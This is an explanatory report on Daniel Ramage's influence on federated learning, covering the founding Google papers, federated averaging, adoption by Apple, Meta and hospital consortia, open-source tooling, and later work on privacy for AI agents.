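# Daniel Ramage's influence on federated learning and privacy research

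## What did Ramage and his colleagues introduce?

Daniel Ramage, a research director at Google, is one of the computer scientists who introduced federated learning, a way to train one machine-learning model across many data holders without gathering their data in one place. Each data holder, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a coordinating server. Ramage has been at Google since 2011 and works on federated learning and privacy technologies, according to his Google Research page. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a retrospective he wrote with Daly, Eichner and others, reports that Google, Apple and Meta all run federated learning systems in production and that such systems now reach millions of devices.

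Phones record what their owners type, which photos they share and which notifications they open. A model trained on these records could predict the next word or pick out the good photos. The usual way to train it would be to copy everyone's records to a data center, shuffle them and divide them evenly among the machines there. But the records are often private, bulky or both. They are also very uneven, since some people type far more than others, and no single phone holds a fair sample of how people in general write.

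### Federated optimization

In *Federated Optimization*, Konečný, McMahan and Ramage (2015) gave this setting its first name. Jakub Konečný, of the University of Edinburgh, did the work while at Google, where Brendan McMahan and Ramage were researchers. Optimization here means searching for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that make its errors smallest. Most methods for distributing this search assumed a modest number of machines, each holding a large random sample of the data, typically of equal size. None of these assumptions holds for phones. A phone may also be able to contact the server only while it is charging and on wi-fi, perhaps once a day. Its processor is mostly idle in between, so extra computation adds little burden, and the priority is to reduce the number of rounds of communication.

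The three authors wrote the goal as

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(w)

Here w stands for the model's parameters, nₖ for the number of examples on client k, n for the total across all clients, and Fₖ(w) for the average error on client k's examples. The weights nₖ/n make every example count equally, regardless of which client holds it. So f equals the average error over the pooled data, and the target is the same model as it would be if all the data were in one data center.

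For their experiment, they used public posts from a large social network and treated each of 10,000 authors as a client. The task was to predict whether a post would get at least one comment, based on its words. They trained on the earliest 75% of each author's posts, 2,166,693 in all, and tested on the rest. Clients had between 75 and 9,000 training posts each, with an average of about 216.

Two existing methods designed to reduce communication, DANE and DiSCO, diverged, meaning that they never settled on an answer. A third, CoCoA, converged, but more slowly than plain gradient descent, the standard procedure in which the clients jointly compute which direction reduces the error fastest and the server takes one step that way per round. Ramage and his colleagues adapted an algorithm called SVRG, in which a client takes many small steps, each based on one randomly chosen example, and corrects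 every step using the gradient (the direction of steepest change in the error) of the whole dataset. They gave clients with more data shorter steps and rescaled the updates for words that only a few clients used. Their version did far better than the existing methods, reaching the optimum in very few rounds, and performed only slightly worse than it did when they shuffled the posts randomly among the clients.

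Ramage and his colleagues tested their method on one dataset with a simple linear model. They acknowledged that they had no theoretical justification for the method, and they left deep neural networks for later.

### Federated averaging

Neural networks came next, and with them the name that stuck. McMahan and his co-authors posted the first version of their paper in February 2016 and published it at the AISTATS conference in April 2017. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, defined federated learning as an approach that leaves the training data on mobile devices and learns a shared model by aggregating updates that the devices compute themselves. (A 2019 survey later widened the definition to take in whole organizations.) Their algorithm, federated averaging, is simpler than the 2015 one. A round goes as follows:

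1. The server picks some of the clients at random, a tenth of them in most of the experiments, and sends each the current model.
2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own examples. It takes a small batch, shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error on that batch, moves on to the next batch, and may go through its data several times.
3. The client sends its new parameters to the server. The examples stay where they are.
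4. The server averages the parameters it receives, weighting each client by its number of examples, and the average becomes the starting model for the next round.

In symbols, the last step is

w(new) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

where wₖ is what client k returns, and n now counts only the examples on the clients taking part in that round. Suppose a model has a single parameter, and three phones with 10, 30 and 60 examples return the values 1, 2 and 3. The server computes 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.5. An unweighted average would be 2, and would let the phone with 10 examples pull as hard as the phone with 60. It makes no difference whether the phones send whole models or only the changes. If the round had started from 2, the changes would be −1, 0 and +1, their weighted average +0.5, and the new value again 2.5.

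If every client takes part and takes a single step using all of its data, this procedure is just gradient descent on f, because the weighted average of the clients' steps equals one step on the pooled data. Federated averaging instead lets each client take many steps before the models are averaged, in the hope that each round achieves more. But the clients' models may diverge, and the average of several good neural networks could be a bad one. McMahan and his co-authors found that a common starting point largely removes the risk of a bad average. When they trained two networks from the same random start on different small sets of handwritten digits, the averaged network had a clearly lower error over the full training set than either of the two. In federated averaging, all the clients in a round already start from the same model.

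### How much communication it saved

The main result was a 10- to 100-fold reduction in communication rounds compared with synchronized stochastic gradient descent, which is essentially the one-step procedure just described. McMahan and colleagues tested five model designs on four datasets. Two of the tasks show how much the reduction depended on how the data was distributed among clients. In the first, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits, with 100 simulated clients holding 600 images each. In the second, a network learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with 1,146 clients. The table gives the number of rounds each method needed to reach a test accuracy of 99% for the digits and 54% for Shakespeare.

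| Task | How the data were divided | One-step baseline | Federated averaging, best setting | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Shuffled | 626 | 18 | 35 times |
| Digits | Mostly two digits per client | 483 | 173 | 2.8 times |
| Shakespeare | Shuffled, equal shares | 2,488 | 192 | 13 times |
| Shakespeare | One speaking role per client | 3,906 | 41 | 95 times |

The largest reduction in rounds came from dividing the text by speaking role. This split most resembles real phone use because some roles have a few lines and others have thousands of words. The researchers guessed that the long roles gained most from extra local training. The smallest reduction, 2.8 times, came from a deliberately extreme split of the digits and was well below the claimed range. With poor settings, federated averaging could even do worse than the baseline. In one run on the extreme split, it needed 1,000 rounds,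 about twice as many as the baseline, and on Shakespeare too many local passes could make training stall or diverge.

The figure also counts only rounds. In the run that took 18 rounds, each participating client made 1,200 small steps per round, while the baseline made one. That trade-off makes sense if phones have idle processing power but limited connectivity, as the work assumed from the start. Its benefit would be much less clear in a data center.

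*Federated Optimization* (Konečný, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) appeared in October 2016, between the first version of that paper and its publication. It described the 2015 method at greater length and explained the case for privacy. An update serves to improve the current model, so the server can discard it after use, and it can never contain more information than the data behind it. The paper linked this to data minimization, a principle from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy. It also acknowledged that users must still trust the server to some extent and that an update may itself reveal private information. For stronger protection, it suggested differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is released, but left the details to future work.

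### The public announcement

On 6 April 2017, two weeks before the AISTATS conference, McMahan and Ramage (2017) presented the idea to a general audience in *Federated Learning*, a post on Google's research blog. Google was testing the method in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. When Gboard suggested a search, the phone stored the context and whether the user had tapped the suggestion, then used this history to improve the model behind the suggestions. Training ran only when the phone was idle, plugged in and on a free wireless connection.

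Much of the post described engineering beyond the averaging rule. The phones ran a miniature version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Because uploads are usually slower than downloads, the team had developed a way to compress the updates, reducing the amount of data uploaded by up to a further factor of 100. They had also designed secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server recover the sum of many updates but not any individual update, though it was not yet in production. McMahan and Ramage did not present federated learning as a replacement for ordinary training. It would not help with recognizing dog breeds, which requires carefully labeled pictures, or with Gmail's spam filter, whose training data are already in the cloud.

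### What was new and what was not

Shokri and Shmatikov (2015), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, had already built a system in which several participants train the same neural network, each on its own data and without sharing it. After a round of local training, a participant uploads the changes to some of its parameters, and a server adds them to a global copy that the others can download from. Participants who shared only 10% of their parameters reached 99.14% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.17% for a network trained on the pooled data and 93.16% for participants working alone. The system could also add differential privacy, and Shokri and Shmatikov already had hospitals in mind as users.

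Shokri and Shmatikov's scheme overlaps considerably with federated averaging, since clients in both train locally and send changes to a server. But in their scheme, participants upload whenever they are ready and choose which parameters to reveal, and the server adds up the contributions without weighting them by the amount of data each participant used. The Google group was mainly concerned with the number of rounds, while Shokri and Shmatikov were mainly concerned with how much a participant gives away. They also doubted the step on which federated averaging depends, remarking that averaging the parameters of neural networks does not necessarily give a better model.

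Earlier researchers had also used averaging. In their patent on the method, *Systems and methods of distributed optimization*, McMahan, Konecny and colleagues (2021) cited a 2010 paper by McDonald and colleagues on training a language-processing model across several machines, and a 2014 paper by Povey and colleagues on training neural networks in parallel with parameter averaging. When every feature appears on every client, the rule for combining updates in the Google group's 2015 paper reduces to the same weighted average the group used in 2016. By then, the group had replaced SVRG's corrections on the client with ordinary training steps, so the server no longer had to collect a gradient from every client in each round.

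Ramage and his colleagues have a solid claim to novelty, though a narrower one than inventing collaborative training. They defined a problem that existing methods handled badly, in which huge numbers of unreliable clients hold unevenly distributed data. They showed by experiment that a very simple algorithm handles it, then put that algorithm on real phones.

### Who gets the credit

Ramage and McMahan are the only people named on all of the founding texts. Konečný is the first author on both optimization papers, followed by McMahan and Ramage, with Peter Richtárik of Edinburgh as a fourth author in 2016. The AISTATS paper lists McMahan, Eider Moore, Ramage, Seth Hampson and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, in that order. The patent stems from a provisional application filed on 16 October 2015, before any of the papers, and names McMahan, Konečný, Moore, Ramage and Agüera y Arcas as inventors. Ramage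 is the third author on all three papers, and he was one of the two people who presented the work to the public. He also spoke about it at a 2017 workshop on machine learning for phones, in a talk titled *Federated learning for model training on decentralized data* (Ramage, 2017).

Readers cannot tell from author lists who had which idea, and biographies are not much help. According to his Google Research page, Blaise Agüera y Arcas "invented Federated Learning". A biography on a website of the IEEE, the engineers' association, lists it among his team's technical contributions, which fits the other documents better. The acknowledgments are also incomplete. In the 2017 announcement, McMahan and Ramage thanked the Gboard team and 25 people by name, but those 25 do not include Moore or Hampson, their co-authors on the paper that gave federated learning its name.

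## What did Apple, other companies and hospitals take from it?

Among adopters, Apple left the clearest public record of what it took from the Google group. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes the system Apple uses to run computations on its customers' devices. The original goal was to help speech recognition handle words that matter to one user, such as the names in that person's contact list, rather than to train neural networks. The data for this stayed on devices, where Apple could not access it. The system therefore sends each device some settings to try, the device measures how well they work on its own data, and the system collects the scores.

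Apple added federated learning later. Its engineers wrote that the many publications on the subject had inspired them to do so. They used federated averaging, for which they cited the 2016 version of the paper by McMahan, Moore, Ramage and Agüera y Arcas. Ramage co-wrote five of the seven works they cited for the field of federated learning. Apple therefore took the learning method from the Google group, but it already had most of the infrastructure to run it.

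### Two systems side by side

Paulik and his co-authors acknowledged that this machinery strongly resembles Google's. They attributed the resemblance to shared needs, since both systems must hand out tasks, keep data on the device and process results on a server. The only other published system they knew of that supported federated learning at scale was Google's, which *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) had described two years earlier. Ramage is one of that paper's 14 authors, but they are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

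In Google's system, tens of thousands of phones may check in with the server in one time window. The server picks a few hundred and gives the rest a time to try again. Because 6% to 10% of phones drop out, it typically picks 130% of the number it needs, ignores those that report late, and abandons the round if too few report in time. By 2019 the system covered about 10 million active devices a day. One model it trained, a next-word model for Gboard with 1.4 million parameters, took 3,000 rounds over five days and used 600 million sentences typed by 1.5 million users. Its top prediction was correct 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the simpler model it was tested against.

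| | Google, 2019 | Apple, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of devices | The server picks from the phones that check in | Each device draws a task at random, with odds set on the server; only devices enrolled in Apple's data collection program take part |
| Storage of individual updates | None; the server holds updates in memory and saves only the aggregate | Temporary, in a central database, with model updates encrypted |
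| Protection of updates | Optional secure aggregation; differential privacy techniques also available | Noise added on the device and again on the server, for differential privacy; no secure aggregation |
| Possible tasks | Training and evaluating models in TensorFlow | Any computation that an app's plug-in can carry out |

Most of these differences come from what each company built first. Secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of many updates, needs a group of phones online at the same time, and a server can arrange that if it chooses the phones. Apple only needed enough devices to report within a reasonable time. It kept each device's results because different teams wanted to combine them in different ways, and a few accuracy scores reveal little about anyone. A model update contains far more information about the user's data. Paulik and colleagues recognized that storing updates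 raised the risk from an attack on the data center, so they added the encryption and the noise for federated learning.

Bonawitz and colleagues wrote that they aimed to generalize Google's system to "Federated Computation", which would run other work besides machine learning. Apple's system could already do this because its designers had started with evaluation rather than neural networks.

### What Apple's results measure

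Apple published results for two uses of the system, both from federated tuning rather than federated learning. Most of the learning in federated averaging happens on the devices, whereas in tuning the devices only test settings and the server does the learning by choosing which settings to try next.

The first use was choosing news articles. An algorithm on the device ranks articles by the user's interests, using a few parameters such as how quickly an article's score falls with age. Each device tried random combinations of these parameters and checked how well each combination predicted which articles the user had opened. The server then narrowed the search to the region of settings with the lowest errors and sent out the next round. One run tuned 6 parameters in 6 iterations, and another tuned 11 parameters in 42 iterations.

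In two live tests, the new settings raised daily article views by 1.98% in the first and 1.87% in the second. Time spent in the app rose by 0.90% in the second test and did not change significantly in the first. These gains were much smaller than the offline ones, and article views rose by almost the same amount in both tests even though the first run had cut prediction error by 86% offline and the second by 23%.

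The second use, and the original one, was speech recognition. About 30 parameters control how a device builds a personal vocabulary from contacts, searches and other sources. Apple had people transcribe a sample of anonymized requests and counted the recognizer's mistakes. On 1,504 requests where the personal vocabulary had come into play, the word error rate (the number of word corrections needed, as a share of the words spoken) fell from 24.4% to 20.1%. On 2,347 requests that used only the general vocabulary, it barely changed, from 14.6% to 14.4%. Requests that used the personal vocabulary made up roughly 3.9% of the assistant's traffic. Apple compared results with and without a personalized recognizer on the device, so the figures don't isolate what the tuning contributed.

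Paulik and colleagues named two applications of federated learning, detecting spoken trigger phrases and the predictive keyboard, and said that such applications had gained traction. They gave no results for either, and none of this is evidence of how well federated averaging worked at Apple.

### Meta and the slowest phone

Meta borrowed the architecture more openly. In *Papaya* (2021), Huba, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that Google's system had inspired theirs, and they kept Google's names for the main server components: coordinator, selector and aggregator. Dzmitry Huba, the first author, is also one of the Google paper's 14 authors.

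Meta changed when the server updates the model. In a synchronized round, the server waits for enough phones to finish before it updates, and phones differ greatly in speed and in how much data they hold. With 1,000 phones training at once, Meta found that the average round lasted 21 times as long as the average phone needed for its training. Adding phones helped less and less, and going from 1,300 at once to 2,600 cut the total time by only 17% while raising the amount of communication by 73%. Google's remedy was to pick extra phones and discard the slow ones, but slow phones tend to have the most data. In Meta's tests, this remedy raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, by 53% for the phones with the most data.

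Papaya can train a model without rounds. Phones join, train and report whenever they are ready, and the server revises the model once it has received a set number of updates, such as 100. It weights each update by the number of examples behind it, as federated averaging does, and also adjusts for how many times the model has changed since that phone downloaded its copy. When Meta trained a next-word model on a population of about 100 million devices, this method was about five times faster than synchronized training and used about an eighth of the communication.

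Google chose synchronized rounds partly because secure aggregation and differential privacy essentially required a fixed group of devices, so Huba and colleagues had to design a different form of secure aggregation that relies on protected hardware. Meta adopted Google's design and worked on a problem that Bonawitz and colleagues had themselves listed as unsolved, which was that algorithms like federated averaging could make efficient use of only hundreds of devices in parallel when many more were available.

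### When the clients are hospitals

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes cross-device learning, which uses phones and similar devices, from cross-silo learning, which uses a few institutions, such as hospitals. Hospitals avoid much of what made the Google group's problem hard. A hospital project has perhaps twenty clients rather than millions, and the organizers know who they are. Each client holds dozens to thousands of patient records, and all of them can usually take part in every round, so the server does not need to sample. Communication is also less of a bottleneck. Hospitals face other difficulties, such as scanners that produce different images, doctors who label images differently, and security officers who must approve the software.

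Hospitals did not need Google to suggest the idea, since Shokri and Shmatikov already had them in mind as users in 2015, before any paper on federated averaging. Bonawitz and colleagues mentioned another group's medical proposal and wrote that their own system as a whole did not directly apply to it, though many aspects would likely be relevant. Hospitals could mainly take the averaging rule and the name from the Google group.

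The largest hospital project here, by number of sites, concerned glioblastoma, a brain cancer that strikes about 3 people in 100,000. No single hospital sees enough cases to train a reliable model. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used data on 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents to train and test a network that outlines the tumor on MRI scans. Sixteen of the sites contributed through a public dataset of 231 cases, which the organizers used to train a starting model. Another 49 trained the model on their own premises, and the last six were held out so that the researchers could test it on data from hospitals not involved in training.

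The sites trained the network by federated averaging. In each round, every site made one pass through its own cases, and a server at the University of Pennsylvania combined the results. Pati and his co-authors referred to the algorithm by name and cited the 2017 paper by McMahan, Moore, Ramage and their colleagues. The public dataset served as an additional client so that the model would not lose accuracy on that data. The organizers stopped after 73 rounds because they had seen no meaningful change since round 42.

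They scored the model by the Dice coefficient, which measures how much the predicted outline overlaps the expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The starting model scored 0.62 on the tumor core, the part that matters to a surgeon. On cases that the participating hospitals had held back from training, the final model scored 33% higher, or about 0.82. The gain for the whole tumor, including the swelling around it, was 16%, although the abstract gives 23%. At the six unseen sites, the gains were 27% for the core and 16% for the whole tumor.

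A model trained on thousands of cases should beat one trained on 231, so these gains are mostly evidence that more data helps. An intermediate model trained on 2,471 cases did about as well on unseen data as the final one, and the difference was not significant. The combined predictions of four models, each trained separately at one of the largest hospitals, were not significantly worse than the final model's, though all four had started from the same public model. The researchers could not compare the federation with training on pooled scans, because the hospitals could not pool them. In earlier simulations of the same task, some of the same researchers had found almost no difference between federated and pooled training.

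Keeping the data local also made mistakes harder to find. One hospital had supplied faulty outlines, and the organizers noticed only after training, when the model scored poorly there. They described long rounds of e-mails, calls and security interviews, and warned that this much effort would remain a major obstacle without automated tools.

### Predicting who will need oxygen

The second large project was a response to the pandemic. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth, Zhong et al., 2021) describes EXAM, a model that uses a chest X-ray, vital signs, laboratory results and age to estimate how much oxygen support an emergency patient will need 24 and 72 hours later. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, organized the study, and twenty institutions supplied 16,148 cases. The organizers began recruiting institutions in March 2020 and released the model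 by the end of October.

Dayan and colleagues used federated averaging, which they credited to McMahan and his co-authors and called arguably the most established form of federated learning. They ran it for 200 rounds with up to 20 clients, each making one pass through its data per round.

The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the 24-hour prediction, models each hospital trained alone averaged 0.795 on that hospital's own test patients, and the shared model averaged 0.920. The local models' average fell to 0.667 when they were tested on every site's patients. At three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training, EXAM averaged 0.944.

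Some of the local models were trained on very few cases. The largest site had 2,994 and the smallest had 24, according to the supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*. Again there was no comparison with training on pooled data. No regulator had approved the model, and its developers said it should be used only for research.

Researchers in both projects used the Google group's algorithm, referred to it by name, and cited its paper. Their software and the medical part of the work, including the labeling rules and the choice of inputs, came from elsewhere.

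### How far adoption has really gone

Cancer imaging researchers have taken up federated learning, but most have only simulated it. In *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, Shi, Li and Cai (2026) reviewed 68 studies published between January 2019 and August 2026. Only six trained a model across real, separate institutions. Among the simulations, 34 studies split datasets into artificial clients, and 32 divided the data by the hospital it came from but did not train across a real network. A few studies fall into more than one group. Only 12 of the 68 tested their model on an outside institution or dataset, and in 36 the only privacy protection was that the data stayed where they were. Shi and colleagues credit Google with proposing federated learning in 2017.

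Heart disease research looks similar. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies from 2022 to 2025. Most used federated averaging, at least as a baseline, but the evidence came largely from past records and often from public datasets or simulated clients. In their tables, the reviewers describe the clients in five studies as simulated.

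When the data did come from several hospitals, federated learning often helped only modestly. One study used data from 16 Dutch hospitals to predict deaths within 30 days of a heart valve procedure. Local models reached an AUC of 0.65, the federated model 0.67 and a model trained on the pooled data 0.68. In another study, of emergency patients at two Korean hospitals, the federated model did slightly worse than the local one, at 0.896 against 0.910. Two large hospitals may have little to gain from training a model together.

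A study from Brazil supports this. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals in all five regions of the country. This study, too, clearly draws on Google's work. Its objective uses the formula that Konečný, McMahan and Ramage wrote down in 2015, with hospitals in place of phones. It also keeps the setting for the fraction of clients that take part in each round, fixed at 1 because every hospital always took part.

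They tried three kinds of model and compared each with what a hospital could achieve alone. Federated averaging raised the average AUC of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, by only 0.0018 and that of a small neural network by 0.0599. A random forest, for which the server collected decision trees from the hospitals instead of averaging parameters, gained 0.0528. The large and statistically reliable gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.3682 from the random forest, though having so few patients made the 95% confidence interval wide (0.0908 to 0.6307).

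At most of the 21 hospitals, the interval included zero, so Wichmann and colleagues could not be confident that joining had helped those hospitals. At one hospital, the neural network did clearly worse than the local model, by 0.0884. The researchers recommended that each hospital check the shared model on its own patients before relying on it.

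## How did software, workshops and collaborators build a research field?

A hospital could adopt federated averaging from the published description, since it had its own data and could look for partners. Research on phones was harder to join, because a graduate student with a better way of combining updates had no access to a million phones. The student could simulate them, but a realistic simulation had to include clients that hold very different amounts of data, drop out partway or appear only at certain hours.

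### A simulator and a language

In early 2019 Google released TensorFlow Federated, open-source software for federated learning experiments. In *Introducing TensorFlow Federated*, Ingerman and Ostrowski (2019) demonstrated it on handwritten digits. The original collection contains 810,000 digits from 3,600 volunteers. The version they used keeps each writer's digits separate, so each writer can serve as a client. A short script runs five rounds of training on one computer, without any phones. In each round, the computer trains on each client's digits and averages the results.

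The software also includes a small programming language for computations spread over many clients. Every value in it has a type, which records both what the value is (a decimal number, say) and whether the clients or the server hold it. One training round takes three operations:

1. Broadcast sends the server's current model to the clients.
2. Map runs the same training function on every client, using that client's data and its copy of the model.
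3. Average combines the clients' results into one value on the server.

As a single expression, this is

new model = average(map(train, [client data, broadcast(model)]))

In the earlier example with three phones, broadcast sends out the starting parameter value of 2, map trains on the phones to produce 1, 2 and 3, and average puts a new value of 2 on the server. This expression, like the code that Ingerman and Ostrowski printed, leaves out the weights. Including them would give 2.5, as before.

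None of the three operations is specific to machine learning. Ingerman and Ostrowski used the same language to compute the average temperature across a set of sensors without collecting the readings. A researcher can try a different rule for combining updates by changing only the last step.

Google's engineers write their own federated computations in this language, then compile them and run them on phones, according to Google's notes to a companion collection of code. The same notes say that in December 2022 the phone code and data formats were open, but the production server was not, because it depended on Google's internal infrastructure. Outsiders got an example server instead, so they could write the same kind of program as a Google engineer but could not run it on Gboard users' phones.

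Krzysztof Ostrowski, a research scientist at Google, led the team that developed TensorFlow Federated, according to *What's in the TensorFlow Federated Box?*, Bala Priya C's write-up of one of his talks. The launch post thanks McMahan and three other colleagues, but not Ramage. Six years later, in *Parfait*, Kiddon and Eruvbetine (2025) introduced the collection of Google projects that now includes TensorFlow Federated and wrote that Ramage and McMahan steer the research program behind it. Neither man appears in their long list of direct code contributors. Ramage's documented role in the software is therefore directing the research rather than programming.

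### Rival software

The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists Google's TensorFlow Federated among six packages for simulation. It lists another six for production, where software must also check who is connecting, encrypt messages and handle deployment to real devices or institutions. The main alternatives to TensorFlow Federated differ mostly in whether they were built for simulation or production.

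| Software | Maker | Purpose and use |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Federated | Google | Research simulation; Google also writes its production computations in it |
| OpenFL | Intel at first, now a Linux Foundation project | Training across institutions, including the brain tumor project |
| NVIDIA FLARE | NVIDIA | Training across institutions; it succeeded the federated tools in NVIDIA's Clara software |
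| Flower | Flower Labs | Research and deployment, from simulations to phones and small devices |
| FATE | WeBank, a Chinese online bank | Joint modeling by companies that cannot pool their data |
| pfl-research | Apple | Fast simulation of federated learning with privacy protections |

Most of these packages serve institutions, which the Google group had not set out to help. Some also work together. According to OpenFL's *Releases*, version 1.9 can run many existing Flower experiments on OpenFL's infrastructure, so researchers can move from Flower to OpenFL without starting again. Flower, which released version 1.25 at the end of 2025, is meant to make federated methods accessible to a wide audience of researchers and engineers.

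### TensorFlow Federated in 2026

TensorFlow Federated moved to the Parfait organization on the code-sharing site GitHub with version 0.79.0 in May 2024. Google has since separated the language from TensorFlow so that it also works with other machine-learning software. The maintainers write that other technology companies have deployed Parfait's technology, but they do not name any.

Developers were still adding code to TensorFlow Federated in mid-September 2026, according to its change log. About a third of the latest 100 changes concern private aggregation. Much of this code is for federated analytics, which computes statistics instead of training a model. It counts or adds up values by category, adds random noise to the totals and withholds categories with too few contributors. Developers have also maintained the learning code, for instance by adding timing measurements to federated averaging.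 Around January 2026, without giving a reason in the log, they removed the component for distributed differential privacy, in which each client adds a little noise so that the total carries enough to protect everyone.

Numbered releases of TensorFlow Federated, the versions that most users install, have almost stopped. The *tensorflow-federated* page on piwheels, an index of installable packages, lists 20 between January and September 2024, ending with 0.87.0 on 17 September. Two more followed. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tensorflow-federated* still listed 0.89.0 as the newest version and dated it to more than a year earlier, so it came out between September 2024 and June 2025. Google's developers continue to improve the code, but researchers who install the latest release get none of the past year's work.

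### The 2019 workshop and the paper that came out of it

Google hosted a Workshop on Federated Learning and Analytics at its Seattle office on 17 and 18 June 2019, three months after the software launch. The participants concluded that the area needed a broad survey of its unsolved problems, and 59 people later wrote one. Peter Kairouz and McMahan, both of Google, conceived, coordinated and edited *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. Ramage is one of the other 57 authors, and the paper does not identify which parts he wrote.

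"Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning" changed the definition of federated learning. In the 2016 definition, the clients were "a loose federation of participating devices". The new definition allows any "multiple entities (clients)" that work on a machine-learning problem under a central server and keep their raw data to themselves. The updates they send should contain only the minimum information needed for the task, and the server should combine them as early as possible. This definition includes hospitals and banks, but excludes networks in which clients communicate only with one another, without a server.

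The broader definition also brought older research under the new name. Kairouz, McMahan and their co-authors acknowledged that cryptographers had been working on computing with encrypted data since the early 1980s, and that others had already used a central server to learn from local data while preserving privacy. They knew of no single work that dealt with all the difficulties of the federated setting, and described the term as a convenient shorthand for problems that often occur together. This was useful because those problems belonged to separate fields, including cryptography, statistics, optimization and computer systems, whose researchers might not otherwise have read one another's papers.

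For outsiders, the most practical part was probably the numerical description of the phone setting, which let academics check an idea against its constraints before writing any code. A typical application has between a million and ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in a round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds and lasts one to ten days, and at least 5% of the participating devices drop out of a round. A phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, and the server cannot select a particular phone by an identifier. A method that needs clients to remember something from an earlier round may therefore fail on phones, even if it works for twenty hospitals.

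Google held a second workshop online in July 2020. A 2023 workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, covered federated learning and analytics in practice. Ramage, Daly and others discussed the same subject in their retrospective a year later.

### The same approach to AI agents

In 2026 Ramage helped write another many-author list of unsolved problems, *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*. It concerns AI agents, systems that act for a user by reading messages, calling other software and sending information. According to the abstract on his Google Research page, such agents challenge accepted principles for building secure and private systems. The paper starts from contextual integrity, a theory associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author. In this theory, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which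 people gave it. A doctor may pass a diagnosis to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. The authors want engineers to design agents to follow such norms, and they present their list to draw researchers in academia, government and industry to the problems.

The full author list has 66 names, as cited in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of how agents obtain and respect users' permissions. Seven of them also appear on the 2019 paper: Rachel Cummings, Adrià Gascón, Marco Gruteser, Kairouz, Ramage, Mariana Raykova and Dawn Song. Cummings and Song were at universities in 2019, and the other five were at Google. Reza Shokri, whose 2015 system with Shmatikov anticipated part of federated learning, is also on the new paper. Of the people who wrote the founding federated learning papers, only Ramage took part.

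Google has also used meetings to promote the subject. Sarah de Haas, another co-author and a lead on Google's research team for agent privacy and security, hosted CPDP's workshop *Contextual Integrity for AI Agents*. It is too early to tell whether a field will form around this list as one did around the 2019 paper. In 2019 Google could already offer a working algorithm, a system on millions of phones and a simulator. The agent researchers start with a theory of social norms, which is much harder to turn into a test that everyone agrees on.

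### People who carried the work onward

Jakub Konečný included the 2015 work in his 2017 doctoral thesis at Edinburgh. By the time of the 2019 paper he was at Google Research, and Kiddon and Eruvbetine list him among the contributors to Parfait's code. He is the clearest example of someone who started in the Google group as a student and stayed in the field.

Dzmitry Huba co-authored the papers on both Google's and Meta's systems. In 2024, Huba wrote with Ramage again, about a Google design that uses protected hardware, as Meta's secure aggregation did.

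Ziteng Sun was at Cornell University when the 2019 paper appeared. A year later Sun, Ramage, Jayadev Acharya and others published *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy*. In local differential privacy, each person's device adds noise to their data before sending it, and the standard definition protects every possible answer equally. Their version lets the designer specify that some answers, such as certain locations or web searches, are more sensitive than others. They showed that this can give the same accuracy with data from fewer people.

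Eugene Bagdasarian, the first author of the 2026 paper, had already collaborated with Ramage on *AirGapAgent* (2024), a defense against outside software that tries to extract a user's private data from a conversational agent. All eight of its authors also worked on the 2026 paper. Bagdasarian, now an assistant professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, also designed a system with Lillian Tsai that checks an agent's proposed actions against the user's intent before they run. Google Cloud has adopted it, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. In *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), Tsai and Bagdasarian thanked Ramage, among many others, for discussions that led to the work.

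### Whose problems did the field study?

A research field that grew out of one company's phones may also have inherited that company's view of which problems matter. There is good evidence for this in the 2019 paper itself. After defining federated learning broadly, the authors assume the phone setting for the rest of the paper unless they note otherwise. They also recommend that researchers test their methods on the three datasets then available in TensorFlow Federated:

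- handwritten characters, with 671,585 images divided among 3,400 writers
- questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, with about 136 million examples from more than 342,000 users
- Shakespeare's plays, divided among 715 characters

The Shakespeare task is a version of one that McMahan, Ramage and their colleagues used to introduce federated averaging. A newcomer who followed this advice would work on a problem Google had defined, using Google's software and data Google had selected.

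But 36 of the paper's 59 authors listed no Google affiliation, and the authors came from 24 institutions besides Google Research. Some brought competing ideas. The paper has a section on split learning, which divides the model itself between client and server, and two of its authors, Ramesh Raskar and Praneeth Vepakomma, came from the MIT group that developed it. Qiang Yang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, also led artificial intelligence work at WeBank, the maker of FATE. The authors warned that the handwriting and Shakespeare datasets they recommended may be too small for questions of scale, and asked researchers to contribute better ones.

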